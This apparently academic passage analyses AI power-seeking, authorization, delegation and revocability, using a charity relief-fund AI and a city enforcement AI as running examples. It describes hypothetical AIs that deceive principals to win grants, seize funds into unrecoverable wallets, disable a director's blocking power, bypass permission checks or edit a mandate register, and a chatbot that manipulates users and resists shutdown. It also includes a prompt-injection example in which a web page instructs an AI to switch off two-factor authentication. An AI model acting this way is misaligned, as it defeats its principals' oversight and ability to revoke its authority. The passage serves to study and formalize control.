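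The charity could reasonably address this by requiring the AI to state in each request how much it already holds and how much it has gained since the board last reviewed the whole mandate. It could also limit how often the AI asks. An honest request would still not count as worrying power-seeking, but the charity would be more likely to notice a pattern across requests. If the AI asked for more money whatever its task, the charity would have a reason to doubt its objectives, even if the AI accepted every refusal.

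### A grant obtained by misleading the principal

Now suppose the AI falsely tells the charity that the bank won't process payments unless the AI can also sign for the reserve account. The charity believes it and signs the form, so the AI gains signing authority over a second account with its principal's permission.

Authorization must require more than the principal saying yes. Otherwise, this AI has done nothing wrong, and any AI could make its gains legitimate by lying well enough. Something similar could have happened in AISI's simulations, where Astra sometimes created fake identities to deceive developers and tried to introduce malicious code into open-source software. If the software's maintainers had accepted the code, they would have approved it in the ordinary way, without knowing what it was or who had sent it.

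The obvious fix, requiring informed consent, is too strict if taken literally. A grant would count only if the principal understood what it was granting and why. No board understands everything about an account it opens, so hardly any grant would count.

In a more workable version, the test is whether the charity would still have made the grant if it had known what the AI knew. The charity would not have signed for the reserve account, so that grant fails the test. If the AI had withheld only the colour of the bank's logo, the grant would pass, because the charity wouldn't have cared. The test also rules out grants obtained by an AI that makes only true statements but omits facts that would have changed the board's mind.

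Limiting the test to what the AI knew keeps it from counting honest mistakes as power-seeking. Suppose the AI forecasts a severe flood in good faith, the charity doubles the fund, and the flood never comes. The charity might regret the grant, but the AI had a competence problem, like Carlsmith's investor who picks the wrong share, and it would be odd to accuse it of seeking power. If it then tried to keep the extra money after the charity asked for it back, the accusation would be fair.

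The improved test is harder to apply. An email or a signature can usually prove that a principal said yes, but the test also requires someone to find out what the AI knew and predict what the board would otherwise have decided. Board members disagree on such questions even about their own past votes, and an AI's knowledge is at least as hard to establish. A flat ban on deceiving the principal, such as OpenAI's default rule, is therefore easier to enforce than a general requirement that consent be informed. The ban doesn't cover every case in which the charity was badly mistaken, but it covers those in which the AI set out to cause the mistake.

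### A mandate so broad that nothing exceeds it

The city gives its enforcement AI a new mandate to take any action that reduces homelessness. The AI suspends hundreds of licences, takes over the planning department and closes the tribunal that hears landlords' appeals. It correctly believes that each step will reduce homelessness. Every step is within the mandate, so the premise that only unauthorized power-seeking is worrying implies that none of these steps is worrying.

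Carlsmith's emphasis on intentions helps here. The councillors who wrote "any action" probably weren't thinking about the tribunal. If they would have been horrified to see it closed, the AI has gained power in a way they didn't intend, even if the text permits it.

OpenAI's 2025 rules suggest a fix that doesn't depend on guessing, which is to let a model acquire resources only if its instructions explicitly authorize it to. If we read the city's mandate in the same way, "any action" is too general to cover taking over a department, and the AI would have to ask for that power specifically. The city would then have to consider each large transfer of power before making it. That would prevent careless grants, but a council that wanted the tribunal closed could still explicitly authorize the AI to close it.

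One could also limit a grant by its purpose, for example by letting the AI spend the relief fund only on disaster victims. This is a weak limit on power-seeking, because power is useful for almost every purpose. An AI that wants to reduce homelessness can do more if it controls the planning department, and more still if it controls the city's taxes. This usefulness is also why people expect AIs to seek power, so a mandate that allows whatever serves its purpose would allow most power-seeking.

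So the AI's authority has to be limited to what it needs for a task of definite size. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege, and OpenAI cited it when it asked for scopes that minimize breadth and access. An AI told to "inspect these 300 buildings by June, with read access to the licensing records" has no reason to control the planning department, but one told to "end homelessness" might, because nobody can say how much power would be enough. With definite tasks, the AI is less useful in situations nobody foresaw, and the city has to do more of the planning itself.

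Even with these repairs, a principal can knowingly grant an AI far too much power, like the city that hands over its courts and electoral roll by valid ordinances. The premise that only unauthorized power-seeking is worrying is therefore false in general. It works better when limited to the worry that the AI is acting against its principal.

### A grant from someone with no right to make it

The charity's treasurer retires in March, but nobody cancels her password. In April she uses it to give the relief-fund AI control of the pension account, believing that this will help. The AI did not ask for control or deceive anyone, and she granted it in the usual form.

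The grant is invalid because the treasurer had no authority over the account by April. If authorization only required someone to grant access, anyone with a working password could authorize access. The premise that the principal must authorize the gain implies that the right person must make the grant, but it doesn't specify how the AI can recognize that person.

OpenAI's chain of command is partly an answer to this problem. In one of its examples, a company sets up an AI to sell cars at catalogue prices, and a customer orders it to sell him one for a dollar. The customer may give the AI some instructions, but not that one. In another, a user asks the AI to follow the security procedures on the company's internal website, but an attacker has altered the page to include instructions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. OpenAI wanted the model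 to notice that these instructions were suspicious and check with the user before acting. Although the user could delegate authority to the page, editing it did not give the attacker the user's authority.

A fuller fix is to trace the grant back. A grant is valid if the person who made it either held the authority in their own right or received it, along with the right to pass it on, through another valid grant. The pension grant is invalid because the treasurer's authority had ended. A grant from the current finance director is valid if the board gave the director power over the account and the right to delegate it. Tracing has to stop somewhere, and where it stops depends on an institution's rules about who may appoint whom. Anthropic's phrase "appropriately sanctioned humans" implies such rules but does not specify them.

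The AI may have had no way of knowing that the treasurer had retired. In that case it accepted control of the pension account innocently, and it would be harsh to call it a power-seeker, but its control is still unauthorized. Someone who innocently buys a stolen bicycle likewise has to give it back. We therefore need to judge the AI's conduct separately from its position. As with the stray pension password, that position is neither granted authority nor acquired control.

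The AI's conduct after it learns the truth is easier to judge. If it tells the board and hands back the account, it has never sought power. If it stays silent and keeps the access, it is maintaining power that it knows its principal never gave it, and Carlsmith's definition would apply as long as its objectives caused it to do so. The same is true of an AI that suspects the treasurer has left and avoids finding out. A rule requiring AIs to check the source of unusually large grants of power would address this wilful ignorance, but would cause a short delay whenever the charity wanted to make such a grant.

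## Authority as a status conferred by rules

The retired treasurer's password still worked after she left, so the charity has to consult its rules to find out whether she still had the authority to give away the pension account. Lawyers and logicians distinguished authority from practical ability independently of reinforcement learning. They treat authority as a status that rules confer.

### Hohfeld's legal power

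The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld argued in 1913 that lawyers used the word "right" for several relations, and he gave each its own name. One of them is legal power, the capacity to change someone's rights and duties by one's own act. When the enforcement office suspends a licence, the landlord loses the right to let the flat and gains a duty to stop advertising it. Hohfeld called the landlord's exposure to such changes a liability. A landlord whose building is outside the city has an immunity, because the office has no legal power to change that landlord's rights and duties.

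An AI that can switch three street lamps on and off has the same POWER as one that can suspend three licences, but only the second can have legal power, because a lamp has no rights or duties to change. Similarly, the steward and the thief can both move the relief fund's money, but only the steward has the legal power to commit the charity to paying for a well.

Rules that confer power usually specify who qualifies, how they must act, and which rights and duties they may change, a list Sileno and colleagues take from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The charity might require that an order come from the AI it appointed, carry that AI's digital signature, and concern disaster relief. An order that fails any of these conditions has no legal effect. As the legal theorist Eugenio Bulygin pointed out, this differs from a punishment, because ignoring a condition of validity is not an offence.

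### "Counts as" in symbols

In 1996, Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot published the first formal logic of rules that confer a status. Grossi and Jones (2013), in *Constitutive Norms and Counts-as Conditionals*, describe it and compare it with later systems. The logic builds on the philosopher John Searle's phrase "X counts as Y in context C". Within a university department, for example, a secretary's signature may count as the professor's. Under a rule of this kind, an AI's payment order can count as a charity's even if the AI isn't a legal person.

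Let o mean "the AI sends a signed order to pay for the wells", let v mean "the charity has ordered payment for the wells", and let s be the charity as an institution. Two expressions do most of the work:

- o ⇒ₛ v means that, in the charity, o counts as v.
- Dₛv means that v holds as far as the charity's rules are concerned.

If the charity has the rule o ⇒ₛ v and the AI sends the order, the logic gives Dₛv in three steps:

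1. Whatever counts as something in an institution has institutional recognition when it happens. The AI has sent the order, so Dₛo.
2. A counts-as rule is also a constraint of the institution, so Dₛ(if o then v).
3. From Dₛo and Dₛ(if o then v) it follows that Dₛv.

The special arrow is necessary because an ordinary "if … then" would attribute power to agents who don't have it. Suppose the finance director's signature on a form counts as opening an account, and the AI persuades her to sign. If the AI gets her to sign, then she signs, so with an ordinary conditional, getting her to sign would also count as opening an account, and the AI would have the power to open accounts. Jones and Sergot reject that inference when discussing someone who influences a priest or registrar to marry a couple: "Institutional power is not transferable in that way." An AI that could always persuade the director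 to sign would have complete practical ability to open accounts but no institutional power to do so.

Their logic allows chains. If the AI's order counts as the finance office's order, and the finance office's order counts as the charity's, then the AI's order counts as the charity's. Some later logicians doubt this principle, called transitivity, and a charity might doubt it too if the chain had ten links and nobody had reviewed the whole chain.

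Deception causes a different difficulty. In Jones and Sergot's logic, the director's signature opens the account regardless of any other fact, including that the AI lied to her. Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo instead use rules with exceptions. In an example that Grossi and Jones adapt from their work, an officer's declaration normally marries a couple, but a higher-priority rule prevents this if the couple have threatened to kill the officer. The charity could likewise adopt a rule that a signature opens an account and a higher-priority rule that a signature obtained by lying doesn't. This would formalize part of the informed-consent test, but someone would still have to discover the lie.

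The legal philosopher Alf Ross thought that a word like "authority" names no further fact behind these rules. He invented a tribe whose members become "tû-tû" if they eat the chief's food, and who must purify anyone who is tû-tû. In Ross's view, the word refers to nothing, but it reduces the number of rules needed. Suppose the charity has four ways of appointing a payment officer, and an appointment has six consequences. Linking each way directly to each consequence takes 24 rules. With the term "payment officer" in between, ten are enough, four for getting the status and six for what follows from it. Grossi and Jones do not endorse Ross's view that such words are empty, and philosophers still dispute it. His account of what the words do is still useful, because it explains how an AI can have authority without differing physically from an AI that has none.

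### Valid, permitted and possible

An agent can have any two of institutional power, permission and practical ability without the third, as three payment orders from the relief-fund AI show.

The charity has told its bank to treat every order signed by the AI as the charity's own, and has separately forbidden the AI to pay for project C. If the AI pays for C anyway, it breaks its mandate, but the order is still valid and the clinic that receives the money may keep it. Similarly, the former priests' sacraments take effect even though the priests are forbidden to perform them.

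On another day, the AI is permitted to pay for project A and its signed order would be valid, but a storm has cut every connection to the bank. The AI has permission and institutional power but can't send the order.

In the last case, under the charity's statutes, the AI's orders are valid only once two trustees have signed its appointment. All the trustees have told the AI that it may pay for project B, but one of them forgot to sign. The bank pays the builder without checking. The trustees permitted the payment, but the order is void, and in principle the charity could claim the money back.

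| Payment order | Institutional power | Permission | Practical ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| For C, against the charity's instructions | Yes | No | Yes |
| For A, with no connection to the bank | Yes | Yes | No |
| For B, with a signature missing | No | Yes | Yes |

A principal can choose whether a limit applies to the AI's institutional power or only to its permission. The charity could have made orders for project C void instead of only forbidding them. The charity could then reclaim the money, but the clinic would have to check the AI's mandate before it could safely spend a payment. If the charity only forbids such orders, the clinic can rely on the payment and the charity bears the loss.

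### Delegation envelopes

Current work on AI agents puts similar rules into a form that software can check. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, define a delegation envelope, the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. If A is the set of actions available to the agent, the envelope D is

D = {a in A : σ(a) and ε(a) and π(a) and ι(a)}

In words, an action lies in the envelope if it is available and meets four conditions, written sigma, epsilon, pi and iota. For the relief fund they might be:

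| Condition | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic, σ | What the task is | "Clean water" means wells in the nine flooded villages |
| Evidentiary, ε | What the AI may rely on | A builder's quotation less than 30 days old |
| Procedural, π | How the AI must act | It logs each payment and uses the charity's bank portal |
| Institutional, ι | Under whose authority it acts | It may spend up to $20,000 on a well without a trustee's approval |

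The AI acts on its own when an action is clearly within its granted authority and asks when the action is at the limit of that authority. If the action is outside its authority, the AI refers the matter to a person or does nothing. An "action" includes who performs it, with which tool and when, so the AI may be allowed to draft a payment order but not to send it.

Software often cannot determine for certain whether a condition holds, so Armesto and Kolb also define a version in which the probability that all four hold must reach a threshold. The threshold can be higher for riskier actions. Suppose the AI assigns a probability of 97 per cent to each condition for a payment, and the four are independent. The probability that all of them hold is then about 89 per cent, so the AI has to ask if the threshold is 90 per cent.

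Making any condition stricter can only shrink the envelope if the set of available actions stays the same, but giving the AI a new tool may enlarge it. Checking actions one at a time is also not enough. The charity may let the AI draft payment orders and approve them, but not do both for the same payment. Similarly, twenty payments of $19,000 to the same builder would each pass a $20,000 limit. Armesto and Kolb add a condition on whole sequences of actions, which can cover the order of steps, the separation of duties and accumulated risk. Someone still has to write that condition, and Sileno and colleagues observe of digital markets that a fraudulent scheme may come to light only after the infrastructure has let it through.

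The stray pension password lets the AI pay out of the pension account, so that action is in A, but it is not in D. The actions in A but outside D are those the AI could take without authority, and a stricter condition adds to them. For example, if the charity lowers the limit from $20,000 to $5,000 but leaves the bank settings alone, the AI has less authority but the same abilities.

An envelope does not show whether an action outside it would be void or only forbidden, a distinction that Jones and Sergot could draw. Armesto and Kolb, executives at the software company Taller Technologies, present their work as a framework and have not tested it. They use "authorized" to mean authorized under an explicit policy, however bad the policy is, so the city that hands its courts to an AI could put the whole transfer inside an envelope.

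### Types of delegation and how permissions narrow

An AI with a large task will often pass parts of it to other AIs. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, treat delegation as a contract between a delegator and a delegate, and distinguish six types. The relief fund could use any of them:

| Type | What the charity's finance director might grant |
|---|---|
| Full | The AI may do anything she may do |
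| Scoped | It may pay only for projects A and B |
| Conditional | It may pay only while the government's disaster declaration is in force |
| Depth-bounded | It may appoint a purchasing agent, which may appoint nobody else |
| Temporal | Its authority ends on 31 December |
| Group | Its authority begins only when two of the three trustees approve |

A single grant can combine several of these. Full delegation is the simplest, but it is the hardest to defend because the AI receives all the director's powers even if it needs only one.

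Permissions should narrow each time they are passed on, which security engineers call attenuation. Suppose the director may pay for any project. She lets the relief-fund AI pay for A and B until December, and the relief-fund AI lets a purchasing agent pay for A until Friday. The purchasing agent may then do only what all three permissions allow, which is to pay for A until Friday. If the relief-fund AI tried to let the purchasing agent pay for C, the new permission would be empty because the relief-fund AI may not pay for C itself.

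Comparing the scope of two permissions is straightforward when one contains the other. But "payments under $500 to anyone" is neither broader nor narrower than "any payment for wells", just as inclusion sometimes leaves two situations unranked. Ibrahim and Li acknowledge that each field has to supply its own ordering of scopes.

Ibrahim and Li's system stores people, agents, permissions and delegations as a network of relations. It authorizes an agent to use a resource only if some human has permission to use the resource, an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that human to the agent, and the agent has an active session in a scope that covers the resource. Ibrahim and Li prove that the system never authorizes an agent unless all three conditions hold. Appointment by another agent therefore can't give an agent access to a file that no human in the chain could open.

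However, the theorem limits the last agent only by the human's permission and that agent's own scope, not by the scopes of the agents in between. Suppose the relief-fund AI has a session covering water projects, and someone gives the purchasing agent it appointed a session covering shelters. The director is allowed to read both sets of files. Unless a condition on the delegation prevents it, the purchasing agent could then read shelter files that the AI can't. To guarantee that scope narrows at every step, the charity would have to add a rule that compares each agent's scope with its delegator's.

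Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, tested the system on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest test, with about 786,000 relations, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds, so an organization could check every action with little delay. The benchmark measured speed and memory, and did not include any agent trying to get round the checks.

### Correct verdicts that nobody can enforce

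Suppose the city gave its enforcement AI a mandate that expired on 31 December. The AI still has the only working administrator account for the licensing database, and rental websites automatically remove any flat whose licence the database lists as suspended. On 2 January the AI marks a landlord's licence as suspended. Under the city's rules the suspension is void, and the landlord may keep renting out the flat. But the rental websites all remove the flat, and nobody at city hall can restore the listings.

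The rules classify this suspension correctly and give the city authority over the licence, but they do not show that the AI controls what happens to the landlord. Jones and Sergot's logic has the same separation. It requires an institution's position to be consistent, but Dₛv does not imply v, so what holds under the rules may be false outside them. Carlsmith's definition at least pairs the designers' intentions with an actual gain in power, whereas a counts-as rule concerns only status.

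Institutional recognition is also weaker than it sounds, because it means only that something follows from the rules and the facts. If moving money to a private account counts as theft under the charity's rules, the logic implies that the charity "recognizes" the transfer as soon as the AI makes it, even if no trustee ever finds out.

Rules can change the status of past acts. In an example from King, Dignum and Jonker, a monarch enacts a law that all fences must be white. Parliament then retroactively repeals the monarch's power to make laws, which undoes the enactment. The charity could annul the AI's appointment from the previous January in the same way. Every payment since then would become invalid, although the money would still be gone and the wells would still exist.

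In Emiliano Lorini and co-workers' version of the logic, as Grossi and Jones report it, X counts as Y in an institution only if every group of its members accepts that X implies Y. This rules out institutions that exist only on paper, but members can accept a rule that nobody enforces. Requiring unanimity also means that an AI could remove limits on its authority by rejecting them. If the enforcement AI is a member of the institution and stops accepting that its mandate can expire, the expiry rule no longer holds under this definition. To prevent this, the modeller would have to exclude the AI from the membership.

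Status can still matter in practice. A bank usually pays because an order counts as the charity's, and a court may order the return of a void payment. Sileno and colleagues explain institutional powers as instruments, because an institution that wants a result it can't produce directly has a reason to give someone the ability to produce it. The AI's authority is good evidence of what it can do as long as it needs banks, courts and officials who follow the rules. Authority becomes weaker evidence as the AI becomes able to act without their cooperation.

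### Joining a model of enforcement

A defender of rule-based definitions can reply that they were never meant to predict outcomes, and that enforcement belongs in a second model. Joining the two is technically feasible. *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, by Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, combines physical causation, counts-as rules and agents' roles in a single logic, which can express both what an act causes and what it counts as.

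The relief fund shows what a joined model adds. Suppose the AI's mandate has expired but its login still works, and the bank may check the mandate once, before the AI can do anything. If the bank checks, it returns the money to the charity. With random goals and γ at 1, the POWER figures match those for the auditor who might recover stolen money, but the joined model also gives the status of the order:

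| The bank's behaviour | Status of a payment order from the AI | POWER of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Always checks | Void | 1/2 |
| Checks half the time | Void | 2/3 |
| Never checks | Void | 5/6 |

The reply is right about the division of labour, but accepting that division means accepting the main point. The status column is the same in every row, so the charity learns about control only from the second model.

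Ibrahim and Li's design already has two such parts: the network of permissions, and a set of programs that intercept each action and check it against the network before letting it proceed. In their example, an AI that reads design documents finds one containing a malicious instruction to publish some code. The AI has permission only to read, so the system refuses the attempt. This protection depends on every attempt passing through the intercepting programs, which their theorem does not establish. An AI that came across a password, for example, could log in to the account directly and bypass them.

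Sileno, Boer and van Engers argue that neither logical conditionals nor causal links fully capture the structure of rules about what counts as what. They propose supervenience instead, a relation in which the institutional facts can't differ unless some underlying facts differ too. If they are right, a modeller can't join the models simply by adding "the order becomes void" to an MDP as one more effect of an action.

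Status also affects behaviour. The bank checks mandates because it would bear the cost of a void payment. If the charity declared every order with the AI's signature valid, the bank might stop checking, and the AI's POWER would rise from 1/2 to 5/6 without any change to the machines. The AI may also be able to influence the bank's behaviour itself, for example by editing the register of mandates that the bank consults. The bank would then check every order, find a mandate that appears to be current, and pay. A model of enforcement that held the register fixed would put the AI's POWER at 1/2 instead of the correct 5/6.

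## Revocability as something the principal can do

A bank that checks mandates half the time follows a fixed rule, so a modeller can treat it as part of the environment. A principal, however, can watch what the AI does and choose how to respond. In the relief fund example, suppose the charity's director acts as principal on the charity's behalf. She can block particular payments or withdraw the fund.

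### POWER when the director can intervene

Suppose the director blocks projects B and C, and every blocked attempt ends in N because the money goes back to the charity. The AI can then end up only in A, N or G. With random goals and γ at 1, its POWER falls from the 5/6 of an unsupervised fund-holder to 3/4. If she withdraws the fund before the AI can pay for anything, its POWER falls to 1/2. Other plans give figures in between:

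| The director's plan | Where the AI can end up | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Never intervenes | A, B, C, N, G | 5/6 |
| Withdraws the fund, but only after the AI has made one move | A, B, C, N | 4/5 |
| Blocks B and C | A, N, G | 3/4 |
| Blocks B and C, and reclaims the fund if it is unspent after a year | A, N | 2/3 |
| Withdraws the fund before the AI can move | N | 1/2 |

These figures apply the definition of Turner and colleagues, with the director's plan written into the rule that determines the next state. The AI's POWER therefore depends on her plan as well as on the fund, so calculating how much POWER a revocable fund gives an AI requires specifying what the director will do. Her speed matters a great deal, since withdrawing the fund one move too late lowers the AI's POWER by only 1/30.

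Suppose the AI has a single chance to disable the director's ability to block, perhaps while the bank updates its software, and its goals concern only what happens to the money. Its POWER will be 5/6 if it disables that ability and 3/4 if it doesn't, so disabling it is POWER-seeking relative to leaving it alone. In a model without the director, both figures would be 5/6 and the loss of her control would not show up. As with the tribunal, though, an AI that was certain to succeed would already have a POWER of 5/6 before it acted, so the charity has to compare the AI's possible actions.

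The comparison changes if the attempt can fail and the director would respond to a failure by withdrawing the fund. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, it leads to an expected POWER of 1/2 + p/3, which is more than 3/4 only if p is above 3/4. Her ability to withdraw the fund therefore protects her ability to block payments, though not against every AI. An AI that cares only about project C gets nothing while the block lasts, so it would make the attempt however unlikely it was to succeed.

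### A criterion with the principal in it

These parts are enough to state a criterion. Authority is revocable within k steps if the principal has a strategy that returns the AI's POWER to its pre-grant level whatever the AI does:

there is a strategy for the principal such that, for every strategy of the AI, POWER ≤ pre-grant level within k steps

The criterion combines published ideas for illustration and does not itself come from the literature.

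The pre-grant level must be the POWER the AI would have had without any offer, which is 1/2 in the relief fund. Once the charity has made its offer, the AI already has 5/6, so measuring from that moment would make every grant look revocable. A temporary freeze also doesn't count as revocation, because at γ = 1 a delay leaves POWER at 5/6 if the AI is certain to get the fund back.

The order of "there is" and "for every" matters. Suppose the AI can move the fund into one of two accounts, and the director can freeze either one but not both. For every choice the AI makes, there is a freeze that would defeat it. But if she can't see which account holds the money, no single plan works against both choices. She can only guess, and if she has to guess before the AI can spend anything, the AI's POWER is 2/3. If she can see where the money went, the single plan of freezing that account works against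 both choices. A strategy is a plan of this kind, with a response to everything she might observe.

Logicians have studied the same order of quantifiers in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman set out in a 2002 article. Its central expression, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ, means that the group C can enforce φ. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) defines this to mean that C has a joint strategy such that φ holds on every run that follows it. The criterion can be written in this form, with the director as C and "the AI's POWER is at most 1/2 within k steps" as φ.

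ATL also has versions for agents who can't see everything. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (2022) requires strategies to be uniform, meaning that an agent must act the same way after any two histories that look the same to her. This rules out the plan "freeze whichever account has the money" for a director who can't tell the accounts apart. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) distinguishes objective from subjective ability. The director has the objective ability to revoke if some plan, such as freezing the account on the left, would work from the actual state. She has the subjective ability only if one plan works from every state she considers possible. A charity needs its director to have the subjective ability, because she can't rely on a plan that would work if she can't tell which plan it is.

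ATL assigns abilities to groups as well as individuals, which is useful because directors rarely revoke anything alone. If the bank has to carry out the freeze, the director and the bank may be able to end the AI's authority together, although neither can alone. The claim that "the charity can revoke the grant" then assumes the bank will cooperate. A careful statement of the criterion therefore lists everyone whose help is needed for revocation.

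The criterion requires the authority to be revocable, not its effects to be reversible, so a grant can meet it even after the AI has wasted all the money. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes a broader idea of control as the ability to set goals and achieve them, and questions whether control consists in dictating what other things do. By that standard, the director has lost control of something important even though she can dismiss the AI at any moment. The broader idea suits a charity that wants to know whether it can still help flood victims, but it doesn't distinguish between obstruction by the AI and a shortage of money. The narrower criterion addresses only whether the AI is in the way.

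### Learning of misuse and acting in time

The criterion covers what the director can do, whether or not she plans to do it. If she could withdraw the fund but never would, the AI's POWER given her plan is 5/6, though she could bring it as low as 1/2. The first figure is the right one for predicting the AI's options, and the second is the right one for checking whether the charity has kept the right safeguards. The difference, 1/3, is the amount of the AI's POWER that depends on her decision.

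A director who knows nothing about the AI's conduct can still satisfy the criterion. "Withdraw the fund today, whatever has happened" is a strategy, and it works if the bank obeys. But she can't use it to get any benefit from the AI, because it ends good administration along with bad. She needs a strategy that leaves the grant in place while the AI keeps to its mandate and ends it before a breach becomes final. If payments take c days to clear, news of a breach takes d days to reach her, and a freeze takes r days, she needs

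d + r < c

If the principal gets daily statements, a freeze takes one day, and payments take three days to clear, she can stop every unauthorized payment. With monthly statements she can stop hardly any, even though she has the same formal right to dismiss the AI. If the AI writes the reports, d has no upper limit, because "whatever the AI does" includes writing false ones.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between technical and institutional control. Technical control concerns whether a system can be monitored, constrained or stopped. Institutional control requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should be. For irreversible decisions, they must be able to act before the consequences become final, as with c in the inequality. The paper criticizes frontier AI oversight because outside evaluators can examine systems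 and give warnings but can't stop anything. In the relief fund, an auditor who received daily statements but had no right to freeze the account would be in the same position. The director might have full authority to freeze the account but receive no statements.

None of this requires the director to approve each payment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that bounded permissions, automated monitoring and tested response procedures can reduce the burden on supervisors. An alarm that freezes the account when an order names an unlisted builder could cut d and r to seconds, but it would also stop some legitimate payments. *The Law of Stop* (2026) treats the power to interrupt an AI as something law has to design, including who holds it, what triggers it, the order in which people act, how a stop can be contested, and who pays for a wrongful one. An administrator who fears personal liability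 for a wrongful freeze may well wait another day, which raises r.

### Four ways of holding the fund

Consider four ways in which the AI could come to hold the fund:

- Granted and revocable: the charity lets the AI make payments from the charity's own account. Payments take three days to clear, the director sees them daily, and the bank will cancel them and end the AI's access on her order.
- Granted and irrevocable: the board wants to protect the fund from future boards, so it deliberately and lawfully signs the money over to a trust and gives the AI the only key.
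- Seized and recoverable: the AI moves the money without permission to another bank. That bank holds new deposits for a week and will return this one if the director complains.
- Seized and unrecoverable: the AI moves the money into a digital wallet that only it can open.

| Case | POWER if the director does nothing | Lowest POWER she can bring about | Meets the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted and revocable | 5/6 | 1/2 | Yes |
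| Granted and irrevocable | 5/6 | 5/6 | No |
| Seized and recoverable | 5/6 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Seized and unrecoverable | 5/6 | 5/6 | No |

The director's options distinguish the cases that POWER alone would treat alike, but by whether she can get the fund back, not by how the AI came to hold it. Revocability and origin are independent, since a charity may be unable to end a grant it made and may be able to recover money it never granted, so neither can define the other. If we defined acquired control as control that the principal can't take back, the trust's AI would have acquired its fund even though the board gave it the only key. The AI that moved the money to another bank would have acquired nothing, because the charity can recover the money.

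Being granted and being revocable are independent properties of power, but they can still go together in practice. A thief usually tries to make recovery difficult, and most people who delegate keep some way of ending the arrangement. An unexplained obstacle to revocation is therefore a good reason to investigate how the AI got its access, though it doesn't prove that the access wasn't granted.

One objection is that an irrevocable grant is not a delegation. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, take roughly this view of software agents that use a person's online accounts. They define a delegation right as a user's revocable authority to have an automated proxy exercise privileges the user already holds. The proxy keeps the user's identity, stays within the user's own permissions and affects only how the user exercises them. Without effective revocation, they argue, the arrangement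 begins to resemble an account transfer or uncontrolled third-party access.

This is a sensible definition of delegation, and under it the trust's AI is closer to a new owner than to a steward. But the case still has to be accounted for, whatever it is called. The board chose to hand over the money, so the trust's AI has broken no rule, while the AI with the secret wallet has stolen from the charity. The charity also can't tell from the word "delegation" in a contract whether it has kept the ability to revoke, so someone has to test that.

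Zhang and Xu also give a reason not to let everybody stop an AI at will. If the platform that hosts an account can exclude a user's agent whenever it likes, the user and the company that builds the agent will invest too little in making it work, since the platform can wait and then demand a share. But if only the user can stop the agent, the company has too little reason to prevent harm to others. Their compromise protects agents that meet a checkable standard and lets the platform refuse the rest. Under this compromise, the relief fund's bank could suspend the AI for documented breaches, while the fund's director could end the AI's authority without giving reasons.

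### Obedience, vigilance and caution

The criterion covers everything the AI might do, whereas published definitions of human control often examine one particular policy. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) models an AI that acts, a person who then decides whether to ask it to shut down, and a second action by the AI. The AI then either shuts down or doesn't, and the person receives some utility, with 0 as a neutral level. The paper's running example is a chatbot rewarded for keeping people talking, which could manipulate a user into staying or open a new window when told to stop.

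They call an AI "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

| Condition | Definition | In the relief fund |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | The AI shuts down with probability 1 if someone makes the request | The AI stops and gives up the fund when the director asks |
| Vigilance | The person requests shutdown whenever, on the information available, she would expect to do better with it than without it | The AI's reports don't lull the director into leaving a bad plan alone |
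| Caution | Shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0 | Stopping the AI halfway through a project does no net harm |

Carey and Everitt prove that an AI meeting all three conditions (obedience, vigilance and caution) has an expected utility of at least 0 for the person. When carrying on would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks the AI to stop, and an obedient AI stops. The result is therefore never worse than stopping, and caution ensures that stopping has an expected utility of at least 0. Without caution, an AI could make itself indispensable, so that even a vigilant person wouldn't want to shut it down.

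Obedience covers even requests that the person would never make. A weaker version requires the AI to obey only the requests it receives, so an AI that would ignore the director's order passes as long as she never gives one. Shutdown also includes any other AIs that the system has set to work. If the relief-fund AI stops but its purchasing agent keeps placing orders, the relief-fund AI doesn't count as shut down.

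An AI can satisfy shutdown instructability while gaining power through manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the cure is valuable enough, a vigilant person will let the AI continue, so the AI meets all three conditions. Similarly, the relief-fund AI could build excellent clinics and trick the charity into handing over the pension account. The director could shut it down at any time but would have good reason not to. Revocability doesn't rule out such cases either, because a grant that the AI obtained by deception may be easy to withdraw.

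### Non-obstruction

Turner proposed non-obstruction in 2020 to explain why people want AIs they can correct. An AI is non-obstructive if activating it doesn't leave people less able to achieve any of a range of goals they might have. Carey and Everitt formalize this by changing the person's utility, along with her behaviour, and checking whether the AI still does at least as well for her as shutting down would.

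In the relief fund example, the charity could have any of four goals, each of which values one of A, B, C and N (nothing gets funded) at 1 and everything else at 0. Without the AI, nothing gets funded. An AI that pays for A at once, whatever the charity wants, therefore obstructs only N. It is useless for B and C, but the charity couldn't have achieved those without it. If a human treasurer would otherwise spend the fund as the charity wished, the same AI obstructs B, C and N. An AI that returns the money on request obstructs none of the four goals under either comparison, provided the charity asks in time.

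The verdict therefore depends on what would happen without the AI, as it did with attainable utility preservation. But non-obstruction is defined by the charity's goals instead of the AI's, so it better describes what the charity could lose.

Carey and Everitt prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change of goals and behaviour that leaves the person's vigilance intact. Non-obstruction doesn't require caution, so it permits an AI that has made itself indispensable. They also show that guessing well what people want can't replace obedience. Their chatbot could manipulate the user into giving the wrong instruction, work out what she really wants, and do the opposite of what it was told. This produces the right result until what the user wants is for the chatbot to do as it is told. Its utility to her is then −1, compared with 0 for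 shutting down.

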